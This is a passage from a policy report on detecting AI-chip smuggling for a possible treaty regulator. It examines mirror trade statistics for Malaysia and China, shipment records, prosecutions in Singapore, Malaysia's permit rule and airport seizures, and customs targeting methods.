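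The alloy could not have shown what Iraq's tubes were for. The Institute for Science and International Security's documents on the Malaysian factory include a June 2002 invoice for tubes of the same alloy that were meant for centrifuge rotors. Analysts needed evidence about the buyer's engineers and workshops as well as its orders. According to the Arms Control Association, the presidential commission found that the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments on Iraq's weapons.

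The commission found a similar weakness in the more successful work on Libya. According to *Case Study*, analysts knew fairly accurately what Libya had bought but often assumed that it could make the equipment work. They judged that Libya could have a nuclear weapon as early as 2007, which proved unrealistic. The commission partly blamed the large volume of reports on purchases, which may have led analysts to give them too much weight.

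The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips, shows that chip purchases could mislead a treaty regulator too. An unusually large order might come from a smuggler or a fast-growing cloud company. Before accusing anyone, the regulator should work out what it would expect to find in each case, and then check. A cloud company, for example, should have paying customers and a data centre with enough power for the chips. The regulator should also record its own specialists' dissent, so the governments it advises know how uncertain the conclusion is.

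### Who could publish the findings

After Iraq, governments had reason to doubt accusations that rested on one country's intelligence. The UN had a more neutral way to investigate breaches of its sanctions on North Korea, through a panel that the Security Council created in 2009. The panel eventually had eight experts, including nationals of all five permanent Council members. They gathered information from governments, studied company and shipping records, and wrote to those they suspected to ask for an explanation. Because Chinese and Russian experts had taken part, the panel's findings were difficult to dismiss as American propaganda.

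But the panel depended on the Council to publish its reports and renew its mandate. In 2011 China blocked the release of a report, which leaked anyway. The mandate had to be renewed every year, and on 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted in favour, and China abstained. The panel had recently been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons. It closed at the end of April, though the sanctions remained in force.

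In October 2024, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. Its first report, published in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Russia cannot veto the team, but the team has no UN mandate and consists only of the United States and friendly countries. A transit country therefore has less reason to answer its questions or accept its conclusions.

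Monitoring under a chip treaty with a consensus rule, such as the 2025 draft, could end the way the UN panel did. The draft gives no independent group the right to publish evidence of diversion. The treaty could establish a permanent panel with that right and require consensus to close it rather than to renew it. Members from several blocs would make the panel's findings more credible. The panel would still need information from governments, and a government unhappy with it could stop providing any. States could keep a fallback by sharing records outside the treaty, as the eleven governments do.

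### How chips differ from centrifuge parts

AI chips are easier to identify than centrifuge parts. An inspector can read the model and serial number on a server, whereas the Malaysian specialists could not tell what the casings were for. But it is harder to show that an order for chips is illicit, because companies and universities in most countries buy them legally, while a Libyan order for 10,000 centrifuges had no plausible civilian explanation.

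Khan's network also differed from chip smugglers in offering rare expertise, so the agencies learned about several customers at once by penetrating it. Chip smugglers don't need such expertise and can buy from the many small resellers that Avellar and Grunewald describe. If the police arrest one group of smugglers, another can approach the same resellers.

Waiting also does more harm with chips than with centrifuges. Libya never received rotors for its advanced centrifuges, and in January 2004 the IAEA found centrifuge parts still in unopened boxes. The CIA could therefore let several shipments through without giving Libya a working plant. A server can start training models soon after it arrives, so agencies that watched a chip network for three years would let the destination country build up usable computing power.

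Nuclear investigators found that uranium particles on Libya's older centrifuges resembled material from the country that had supplied them, which supported other evidence of the centrifuges' origin. Used chips carry no comparable trace, so inspectors would have to rely on serial numbers or cryptographic identities.

Finally, agencies in two countries spent years investigating Khan's network because it was selling the means to make nuclear weapons. Under the 2025 draft, three servers are enough to form an illegal cluster. Intelligence agencies might pursue a ring that moved thousands of servers, but they are unlikely to place an informant inside a company that sells only three of them.

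## Trade statistics and the Malaysia–China server gap

Customs offices routinely record cargo, whereas intelligence agencies have to choose which smugglers to watch. When a server moves lawfully from one country to another, the exporter files a customs declaration in its own country and the importer files another on arrival. Government statisticians add up these declarations and publish the totals, so anyone can compare one country's recorded exports with the other's recorded imports.

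Economists call the difference between these mirror statistics an asymmetry. A British government guide, *Reasons for trade in goods asymmetries*, explains that UK figures for imports from France should in theory match French figures for exports to the UK, but such pairs often differ.

Smuggling can make two countries' trade records disagree, because a smuggler may need to lie to only one of the two customs offices. If a trader exports restricted servers from Malaysia as "computer parts" and the Chinese buyer declares them as servers, they count toward China's server imports from Malaysia but not toward Malaysia's server exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published by Epoch AI on 17 September 2026, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6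 billion of server exports to China. It describes this gap as "consistent with" smuggling. The gap is not proof, because differences in how countries keep their records can also produce gaps.

### How customs offices classify a server

Nearly all trading countries classify goods with the Harmonized System, a shared list of numerical codes. Four digits give a broad heading, and six digits give the most detailed category that countries share. Heading 8471 covers computers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Nvidia classifies its AI servers under 8471.50, a category for processing units. It classifies its accelerators, the circuit boards that carry AI chips, under 8473.30, which covers computer parts.

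Neither code distinguishes restricted products from unrestricted ones. A server with eight H100s and a server that runs a company's email can both fall under 8471.50. Countries may add further digits, but these differ by country, so international comparisons usually stop at six. The Taiwanese database that Tom's Hardware used is coarser still, giving only the four-digit heading, which also includes laptops and tablets.

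Searching trade data for chips instead of servers would not solve this problem, because customs offices classify a finished machine as a machine, whatever chips it contains. According to AEI's *How does semiconductor trade work*, the United States reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, while worldwide chip exports were around $800 billion. Those imports and domestic production together could account for only about half of US chip consumption. Much of the rest presumably arrived inside phones, computers and other products.

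### Why honest records disagree

The United Nations' *Guidelines on Analyzing and Reducing Bilateral Asymmetry* (2019) identify three main causes of mismatches between two countries' trade figures: the two may name different partner countries, value the goods differently, or count different kinds of cargo.

How each side records the partner country matters most for the Malaysian case. International guidelines recommend recording imports by country of origin, where the goods were made, and exports by last known destination. China's customs statistics follow this convention. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a Hong Kong trader, who sells it on to Shanghai, Malaysia may correctly record an export to Hong Kong while China correctly records an import from Malaysia. UN trade data treats Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, so the resale also appears as a second export,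 from Hong Kong to China.

The two sides also include different costs. Exporters report goods "free on board", which leaves out international freight and insurance, while importers usually report "cost, insurance and freight", which includes them. The importer's figure should therefore be slightly higher even when no goods have gone missing.

Finally, countries differ over which cargo they count as trade. Under the general trade system, a country counts goods that enter its territory, including its free trade zones and customs warehouses. Under the special trade system, it leaves out goods that stay in some or all of those places. Neither system normally counts cargo that only changes planes on its way elsewhere. A trader who replaces the paperwork during such a stop may therefore leave no trace in the transit country's trade totals, although the airport and airline still have records of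 the cargo. The OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) calls re-exports the largest source of distortion in merchandise trade statistics.

Governments also withhold some figures. DOSM, Malaysia's statistics department, says in a paper on asymmetries in the country's trade data that confidentiality can keep some tariff codes out of published statistics. This might happen, for example, when a code covers so few companies that the total would reveal one firm's sales.

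The table shows how different routes would appear if Malaysia and China both followed the usual conventions. "Built in Taiwan" stands for any server made outside Malaysia.

| What happens to the server | Malaysia's export record | China's import record | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in Malaysia and sold directly to China | Server to China | Server from Malaysia | None |
| Built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong | Server to Hong Kong | Server from Malaysia | China's total is higher |
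| Built in Taiwan, imported into Malaysia and openly re-exported | Server to China | Server from Taiwan | Malaysia's total is higher |
| Built in Taiwan and moved between planes in Malaysia | None | Server from Taiwan | None |
| Built in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia, with papers naming Malaysia as the origin | "Components", or none | Server from Malaysia | China's total is higher |
| Built in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia, with papers naming Taiwan as the origin | "Components", or none | Server from Taiwan | None |

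Two of these routes produce the kind of gap that Juniewicz found, and one of them may be ordinary trade through Hong Kong. Smuggled servers also do not appear in the comparison if the Chinese importer correctly declares that they were made in Taiwan. The gap may therefore include some legal trade and miss some smuggling. Malaysia's $0.6 billion may include re-exports that China counts as Taiwanese, in which case even more of China's $3.8 billion would lack a matching Malaysian record.

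### Freight, delays and ordinary errors

Freight and insurance explain very little of the gap. If they added 10 per cent to the value of the goods, $0.6 billion of recorded exports should appear as $0.66 billion of recorded imports, which accounts for $0.06 billion of the $3.2 billion gap. To explain all of it, freight and insurance would have to cost 533 per cent of the value of the goods. The true margin is probably well below 10 per cent, because AI servers are expensive for their weight.

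The missing servers would also have had freight costs, so their export value is a little lower than $3.2 billion. Removing a 10 per cent margin from China's entire total leaves about $3.45 billion, and subtracting Malaysia's $0.6 billion leaves $2.85 billion of exports with no matching record.

Shipping delays do not explain much of the gap either. A server that left Malaysia in December 2023 and reached China in January 2024 would appear only in China's figures for the period, which would widen the gap. A server that left in December 2025 and arrived in January 2026 would appear only in Malaysia's figures, which would narrow it. China's imports averaged about $160 million a month over the two years, so a month's delay at the start of the period could explain a gap of roughly that size, before subtracting the effect at the end.

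Statistical error could also explain part of the gap. *Bilateral trade asymmetries*, a study of 15 Asia-Pacific economies, cites a rule of thumb that data count as accurate if the difference is no more than 20 per cent. Even if China's total were too high by 20 per cent of its value, that would account for only $0.76 billion. Error, freight and a month's delay would together explain less than $1 billion, leaving more than $2.2 billion unexplained.

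The same rule of thumb limits how useful mirror statistics could be to a treaty regulator. An error of 20 per cent in Malaysia's $0.6 billion would be $120 million. At about $250,000 for eight H100s, that would pay for the chips in 480 servers, far more than the three that can form an illegal cluster under the 2025 draft treaty. The comparison could reveal large-scale smuggling, but it could not distinguish a ring that moved a few dozen servers a year from clerical error.

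### Other innocent explanations

The servers may have been assembled in Malaysia, which has server factories. That would explain why China named Malaysia as the origin, but not why Malaysia failed to record the exports. If a factory had sold its servers directly to China and declared them correctly, they would appear in both countries' totals. Assembly could create a gap only if something else also happened, such as a sale through Hong Kong or through a free trade zone that Malaysia's figures leave out.

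An analyst could test the Hong Kong explanation by adding up Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong, Singapore and other likely stops. If the total were much less than $3 billion, indirect sales could not account for the gap. A larger total would be inconclusive, because some of those servers would have stayed at these stops. Even if the explanation were correct, the exports could still be illegal, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, and sending a restricted server there without a licence would violate them.

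Misclassification can be an honest mistake or part of the smuggling. A Malaysian exporter might declare a server without its memory and storage as computer parts, while the Chinese importer declares it as a server. An analyst could check for this by adding 8473.30 and other electronics codes to the comparison. If Malaysia had recorded roughly $3 billion more in parts exports to China than China recorded in parts imports, the missing servers would probably be in that category, but the data wouldn't show whether the misclassification was deliberate. Malaysian customs officers have seized AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), and as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026).

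The prices China recorded could also be false. A company that wants to move money out of China can agree with a foreign seller to overstate the price of its imports, pay the inflated bill and keep the difference abroad. China's statistics would then overstate the value of an ordinary shipment. Comparing the number of servers each country recorded would help, because an inflated invoice doesn't change the count. If the two countries had recorded similar numbers of servers at very different prices, false invoices would be more likely than missing cargo.

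The servers might also have contained no restricted chips. Server trade totals don't show which processors the machines contained. Average prices offer a clue, since a server with eight H100s costs many times more than an ordinary one. The 72 servers that Malaysian customs seized in June 2026 were worth about S$232,000 each. If China's $3.8 billion covered a few thousand machines a month at a tenth of that price, most were probably ordinary servers. But an average can mislead when expensive and cheap machines share a customs code. Some AI servers were legal to sell to China for part of this period, because Nvidia made less powerful chips that complied with US rules.

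Servers without restricted chips would not explain the gap by themselves, because their exporters would have had little reason to hide them from Malaysian customs. Exporters of restricted servers also had less reason to hide them before July 2025, when Malaysia began to require permits for exports of US AI chips, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Until then, an honest declaration could still have attracted the attention of US investigators, but the exporter needed no Malaysian permit. Monthly figures could help separate these motives. If the gap widened sharply after July 2025, exporters were likely evading the permit rule. If it was already large in 2024, they must have had some other reason to hide the goods, or the gap must have a statistical cause.

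Enough computers were entering Malaysia to supply a trade of this size. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Its exports of computer parts to Malaysia rose from $15 million to $61 million in the year to March 2025. But Tom's Hardware points out that buyers may have been rushing to beat a US licensing rule due to take effect in May 2025, and that at least some of the machines went to Malaysia's own data centres.

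Smuggling could therefore plausibly explain a large part of the gap, and the known cases of false labelling support this explanation. Indirect sales, misclassification and false invoices could also each explain some of the gap, and the two totals are not enough to tell how much. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the whole $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 H100s, but the real number would be lower because servers contain other expensive parts.

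### What individual shipment records show

Some customs offices and trade-data companies also provide records of individual shipments. A typical record gives the date, exporter, importer, customs code, a short description and the declared value. C4ADS used such records from Southeast Asia to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that it says went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is close to the price of eight H100s.

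AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) had made a similar but smaller finding, tracing six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip also subject to US controls. One trail ran from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan and Vietnam to a company in Suzhou, China, whose name closely resembled that of the Vietnamese company involved in July and October 2024.

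This record is much more useful to an investigator than a national total, which doesn't identify any company to question. The chip model shows whether US rules restricted the product on the date it moved. The company names can be used to find ownership records, which might show that the Vietnamese and Chinese companies had the same owners. The date and value can help match the shipment to an airline's waybill or a distributor's invoice. If the exporter had signed a statement that the chips would stay in Vietnam, the record would be evidence that the statement was false.

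Shipment records can also reveal a standing arrangement between two companies. Ten shipments at regular intervals suggest one, whereas a single shipment might be a return or a repair. C4ADS reports a consistent pattern of chip movement across the 50 shipments it covers.

But these records capture only a small part of the trade. The 50 shipments are worth about 0.4 per cent of the Malaysia–China gap, even though they cover more countries and a longer period. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. A search for Nvidia products will miss a shipment declared as "electric components", and an exporter who writes "H100" on a customs declaration is either careless or believes that the local authorities will not object. Shipment records are therefore best for catching people who have not tried very hard to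 hide, and a regulator who relied on them would get a misleading picture of how smugglers usually work.

These records can also be wrong, because the trader writes the description and nobody may have opened the crate to check it. A fraudster could describe cheap or broken hardware as H100s to justify a large payment abroad. The same product may appear under different spellings, or twice if the exporter corrects a declaration. The findings of C4ADS and AEOW/INPACT are allegations based on documents, and a prosecutor would need to confirm them with invoices, serial numbers or the chips themselves.

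C4ADS found Chinese government records of purchases at the other end of the route. Universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They had bundled the chips into contracts worth millions of dollars and bought them through companies without credentials. To link these purchases to export records, which show how similar chips travelled, an investigator would still need a serial number or a company that appeared in both sets of records.

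Trade totals and shipment records are most useful to a regulator when combined. A large gap between two countries' totals would suggest which route to examine and in which months. Shipment records for that route could then supply company names, and inspectors could ask the companies in signatory states for their invoices. According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), BIS already looks for diversion using a mix of trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures and checks on overseas buyers.

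### Reliance on the destination's own figures

The Malaysian gap is visible only because Chinese importers declared the servers and the Chinese government published the totals. Importing the chips is not a crime under Chinese law, so a Chinese buyer has little reason to lie to customs at home. The buyer may also need a valid import declaration to pay its foreign supplier through a bank, reclaim tax or resell the servers openly. Importers' records are often more reliable than exporters' because customs offices check imports closely to collect duties and taxes.

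A state outside the treaty that wanted to protect its suppliers could obscure its server imports without falsifying anything. It could stop publishing the figures, merge them with laptops under a broader code, or list the country of origin as confidential. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine brought new sanctions. Analysts could still use its trading partners' export figures, but these cannot show goods that the partners' exporters had hidden.

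If the destination discouraged its companies from buying foreign chips in order to support its own manufacturers, it could also unintentionally give importers a reason to start mislabeling servers on arrival. Both totals would then be too low, and the gap would shrink while smuggling continued. A smaller gap is therefore not good evidence that enforcement has worked, unless other evidence, such as a rise in black-market prices, also suggests that it has.

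The method would be much stronger between signatories, because two governments with a suspicious gap between their totals could exchange the underlying declarations and match them one by one. Statisticians call this a reconciliation study, and the UN guidelines provide templates for it. A treaty could make such studies routine for AI servers. Its members could also agree on a common extra code for servers that contain controlled chips, which would exclude email servers and laptops from the comparison. An exporter could still lie about the code, but that would be a specific false statement that a prosecutor could use.

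These comparisons would help detect diverted chips but not intercept them. Epoch AI published its analysis almost nine months after the end of the period it covered. Treaty members could exchange data faster, perhaps every month, but that would still be too slow to stop air cargo, which can get from Malaysia to China in a day.

### Epoch AI's import database

If the destination stopped publishing, a regulator could still study what the transit countries imported. Epoch AI's open database, AI chip imports, uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate how AI chips are distributed around the world. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Lucio Melito and Juniewicz introduced a tool for exploring the data in October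 2026, and Epoch AI updated the database on 12 November.

The database lets an analyst compare trade records across many countries instead of just one pair. A single pair can mislead when a server passes through a third country, as the Hong Kong example shows. The analyst can check whether exports missing from one pair's records appear in another's. The analyst can also estimate how many chips should have remained in each country by adding imports to domestic production and subtracting exports. If the estimate is far larger than the country's data centres could hold, some of the chips have probably left without a record.

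Malaysia shows why this test would often be inconclusive. Its data centres have a capacity of about 1.4 gigawatts, and industry estimates suggest that roughly half serves the Chinese market, according to Teoh. Since 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts, that capacity could power more than a million H100s. The roughly 100,000 that $3.2 billion might have bought would need less than a tenth of it. That many chips could leave Malaysia without its imports looking too large for its data centres. Many of those data centres also run ordinary servers, and outsiders don't know the exact mix. The test would work better in a country that imported thousands of AI servers but had only a few small data centres.

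Chinese companies can rent chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet without importing them, so a country's share of the world's chips differs from its share of their use. The database estimates where the hardware is, but a regulator would need the data centres' customer records to find out who is using it. Teoh reports that Malaysian rules do not require data centres to reveal their end users.

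## Customs enforcement in Singapore and Malaysia

Police and customs officers can question companies and inspect shipments to find smugglers, whom trade totals cannot identify. On 26 February 2025, officers in Singapore raided 22 locations, seized records and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025), the wider investigation covered 22 individuals and companies.

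An anonymous tip led Singapore's police to detect a possible diversion of servers, but too late to intercept them. Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), Shanmugam, the minister responsible for the police, said that the tip did not come from any government and that the United States had not asked Singapore to act. He did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia, and said only that they "may contain Nvidia chips".

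### Why the charge was fraud

Singapore does not enforce export controls that another country imposes unilaterally, as the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains. A company there may therefore re-export a server in breach of US rules without that act alone breaking Singapore law. But lying to obtain the server can be prosecuted as fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

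ThePrint's *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro* quotes charge sheets in which police accuse the men of falsely promising that the servers would go only to authorised recipients. Such a promise can make a later resale evidence of a crime, though it does not stop a dishonest buyer.

Shanmugam also suspected that companies had misstated the servers' final destination in customs documents, which would mean they had deceived Singapore's agencies. But the fraud charges that police described in July 2026 concern only statements to suppliers.

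Fraud is an awkward substitute for an export offence. If the buyer promises nothing, or the supplier knows the truth, there may be no fraud even if the chips end up in a forbidden country. The best evidence of what the buyer promised is also likely to be in the supplier's files, which may be abroad.

### The charges against Aperia

In March 2025, Singapore prosecutors told a court that a server fraud case against three men involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). A lawyer for Alan Wei Zhaolun, one of the three men, asked for proof of the value of Wei's alleged transactions.

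Wei had been chief executive of the Aperia group of companies. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei and two colleagues, Aaron Woon and Jenny Lim, told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers it was buying. Prosecutors charged Lim in April 2026 and three Aperia companies that July. They also accuse Wei of putting about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a house worth S$55 million, which the police have barred anyone from selling.

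Li Ming, the third of the original defendants, allegedly deceived Super Micro through another company, Luxuriate Your Life. Police say Li claimed the company would keep its servers and lease them out.

Wei pleaded not guilty, according to *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026). Wei's lawyers said their client and the three companies would contest every charge. They added, in a statement reported in *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026), that the transactions had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions, and asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account. The cases against the other defendants were still pending at that time. Hess describes the alleged scheme as rerouting servers to China, but the police statement of July 2026 does not mention China.

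On 13 November 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that two companies where Shi held senior posts allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. If each server held eight chips, the total would be 7,336. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that Shi faces one charge per transaction, for allegedly consenting to money laundering by the two companies.

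These charges treat the servers as the proceeds of fraud. Police can therefore pursue the next buyer without having to show that anyone broke an export rule. The sales would also be evidence against Aperia, since a company that resells 917 servers is not their end user.

### Evidence held in other countries

Shanmugam told reporters in March 2025, "We have no visibility beyond our borders." Singapore had asked Malaysia where the servers went next and had asked the United States for information about the suppliers.

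According to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, police could not rely on what companies had declared in Singapore, so they needed to check it against records from the countries that the servers came from and went to. The ministry said that Super Micro gave limited cooperation. Singapore asked US authorities for help with the company on 7 July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September, but by November 2026 it had received only limited information or assistance. This is one government's account, given while the ministry was defending its own handling of the investigation, but it suggests that a transit country can struggle to get evidence from the country whose export rules are at stake.

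On 24 November 2026, The Star reported in *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that Singapore and the United States were setting up a mechanism to help enforce US chip export controls.

Singapore's customs officers also see only a small part of the goods billed to companies there. In February 2025 a minister told Parliament that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue, AsiaOne reports. The other products that Nvidia billed to companies in Singapore went elsewhere. A regulator who relied on billing addresses to decide where to send inspectors would often choose the wrong country.

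### Malaysia's permit rule

In June 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Less than a month later, on 14 July, the ministry introduced a rule on exports, transit and transshipment of advanced AI chips. The rule took effect immediately and requires a permit and at least 30 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025).

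The legal text is narrower. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the ministry acted under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" provision for goods that are not on Malaysia's control list but might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The rule works in three steps:

1. A trader who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips may be used in a "restricted activity" must notify the ministry at least 30 days before moving them.
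2. The ministry decides whether the movement needs a permit.
3. If it does, the trader must apply with a re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export classification.

The third step makes Malaysia's decision depend partly on the exporting country's decision. A trader who could not get a required US re-export licence would lack the papers needed for a Malaysian permit. The chip categories largely follow the US definitions, although the directive does not limit them to chips of US origin.

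But "restricted activity" means work on weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or dealings with anyone involved in such work. Selling chips to a Chinese internet company that wanted to train a chatbot might fall outside this definition, and Baker McKenzie was unsure how strictly the ministry would treat such sales. Some chips may need a permit whatever their purpose, if they meet the technical descriptions on Malaysia's separate list of strategic items. When customs officials later said that a shipment needed a permit under the Act, press reports did not specify which provision applied.

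In 2025, Malaysia also investigated reports that a Chinese company in the country was using servers with Nvidia chips to develop AI. It found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced semiconductors, according to The Standard. That finding is weak evidence about smuggling, because the reports concerned engineers who brought their data to chips in Malaysian data centres, so the company had no need to export the chips. Other companies could still have been sending servers abroad.

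### Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysian customs officers intercepted two shipments of AI servers in 2026, both in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. Customs formalities are lighter there, but the permit rule still applies because it covers transit and transshipment.

| | June seizure | October seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Date of inspection | 5 June 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
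| Cargo | 72 servers | 30 servers |
| Value | 52.9 million ringgit ($12.9 million) | 49.5 million ringgit ($12.1 million) |
| Average value per server | About $180,000 | About $400,000 |
| Declared contents | "Computer components" | Electric components |
| Origin | An Asian country | An Asian country |
| Next destination | Another Asian country | Another Asian country |
| Public announcement | 26 June | 28 October |

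The June servers had passed through the zone "without the necessary permits", according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026). The documents listed Malaysia as a transit stop, which officials described as a way to get around restrictions on a direct shipment. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) notes that customs did not name the chip manufacturer or the syndicate it held responsible.

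The October dollar figure comes from Evertiq's *Malaysia seizes AI servers in suspected chip smuggling network* (2026). The October servers were worth more than twice as much each as the June ones, so they may have contained newer chips. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) describes the authorities as closing in on a syndicate. Fortune reports that officials believed the same group was behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June.

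If they are right, the group lost 72 servers but was using the same zone at the same airport four months later, with almost the same false description. It may have been getting enough other shipments through to absorb the loss. The two seizures together were worth about $25 million, less than 1 per cent of the $3.2 billion gap in the 2024–2025 trade figures.

Officials refused to name the countries of origin or destination in either case because their investigations were continuing. China is an obvious possible destination, since Malaysia adopted its rule after US pressure over chips going there, but neither announcement confirms this. In both cases, a Malaysian company had facilitated the shipment, and customs called it in to assist the investigation.

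### How customs officers choose what to open

Customs officers at a busy airport cannot open every crate, so customs services collect information before the goods arrive and use it to pick out suspicious shipments. The main source is the advance manifest, a list of cargo that the airline sends ahead of the flight. A typical entry gives the sender, recipient, number of pieces, weight and a short description. Software compares each entry with rules and past shipments, and officers can then X-ray or open the shipments it flags.

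One common check compares a cargo's declared value with its weight. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 72 of them would weigh more than 9 tonnes. At the value customs gave for the June cargo, they would be worth about $1,400 per kilogram, far more than cases, cables and fans. A smuggler can avoid the check by declaring a low value, but the invoice or insurance may then show a higher one. The check also flags legitimate shipments of phones and processors, which are expensive for their weight too.

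Officers may also look closely at new traders, particularly recently registered companies with no history in electronics, but this would work better against some businesses than others. A reporter at Shanmugam's press conference said that Luxuriate Your Life dated from 2021, which would make it about two years old when Li allegedly approached Super Micro. Its name might have prompted questions, but Aperia Cloud Services sounds like a company that would buy AI servers. The manifest also might not name the real buyer. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with illegally sending AI chips to China through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore, and a freight company may have shipped goods lawfully for years.

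A mismatch between a shipment and its declared description can be a more specific sign. It would be odd to pack loose electric components in thirty identical crates of well over 100 kilograms each, and an X-ray would show complete machines. The X-ray would not easily show whether they were AI servers or ordinary ones, so an officer would still have to open a crate and read the model number.

False alarms limit all these checks. Suppose that 100,000 consignments of electronics pass through an airport and 20 of them contain smuggled servers. A rule that flags 90 per cent of the smuggled consignments and 2 per cent of the legitimate ones would flag 18 smuggled consignments and about 2,000 legitimate ones. Officers would have to open 112 consignments for every smuggled one they found. If they opened only those that a second, equally accurate rule also flagged, they would find about 16 smuggled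 consignments among 56. This assumes that the two rules' errors are unrelated. In practice the errors often overlap, for example when a new but honest company ships expensive processors.

A tip that names a company or a flight can avoid much of this work. Tips are also the only one of these methods known to have worked in the two countries. In Singapore, a tip started the fraud investigation but did not stop the servers. In Malaysia, officials said that officers found both shipments during inspections, but not why they had picked that cargo. The false descriptions may have drawn officers' attention, or officers may have noticed that they were false only after opening the crates. By October, customs might also have been watching for names from the June case. A treaty regulator that wanted to copy Malaysia's success would need to ask why officers inspected those shipments.

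A commentary from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) argues that Singapore regulates entry and exit points relatively well but has limited visibility inside warehouses, where smugglers can relabel and redirect goods. It recommends tracking high-risk goods throughout their journey and using AI to spot unusual stock movements. These measures would probably help most with servers declared correctly on arrival, since the system would not track a crate declared as "components".

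### What a treaty would add

A treaty could require every member to make the unauthorised export, transit or re-export of AI chips an offence under its own law. Prosecutors in Singapore could then charge a company for sending the servers on, without proving that it had deceived Dell or Super Micro. Singapore's objection to enforcing unilateral controls would no longer apply, because it would have agreed to the rules. Malaysian officers would not need to link a shipment to weapons, and the ministry could not withdraw the rule just because US pressure had eased.

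Members could also share cargo data. If the technical body in the 2025 draft treaty passed its transfer approvals on to customs offices, officers in a transit country could hold any AI server without one. A smuggler would respond by declaring the servers as something else, as in both Malaysian cases. Shared data would expose this if the exporter had declared servers at the first airport and somebody had changed the description on the way. Software could use the waybill number to compare the two declarations before the plane landed. If the description was false from the start, the records would match, and officers would again depend on weight, trading history and tips.

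The treaty could require members to tell each other where seized cargo came from and where it was going. Malaysia may have shared this privately with the United States or the countries concerned, but nothing in its announcements obliged it to. A useful report would include the serial numbers, the sender, the intended recipient and the flight. The country of origin could use these details to find the distributor that sold the servers and stop its next shipment, and other customs offices could add the names to their checks. The reports could stay confidential so that governments could warn each other without compromising an investigation.

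The same duty would have to cover requests for evidence. The draft treaty gives a member five days to answer another member's demand for clarification. Singapore waited 16 months for US help with Super Micro and got little. A deadline alone would not solve this, because a government can reply on time and disclose almost nothing. The treaty could also specify the records a member must obtain from its own companies, such as end-use statements and lists of serial numbers.

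None of these duties would bind a transit country that stayed outside the treaty. Malaysia's rule shows that such a country may still police its airports if an important trading partner presses it to, and Malaysian officers did stop two shipments. But the country could choose which partner to tell about the shipments it stopped, and the treaty's inspectors might learn only what newspapers reported.

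## Site inspections in the Super Micro case

Customs officers see servers only in transit, but a site inspector can visit the buyer months later and check whether the servers are still there. US prosecutors allege that in 2025 a group of smugglers tried to defeat such checks by filling warehouses with replica servers.

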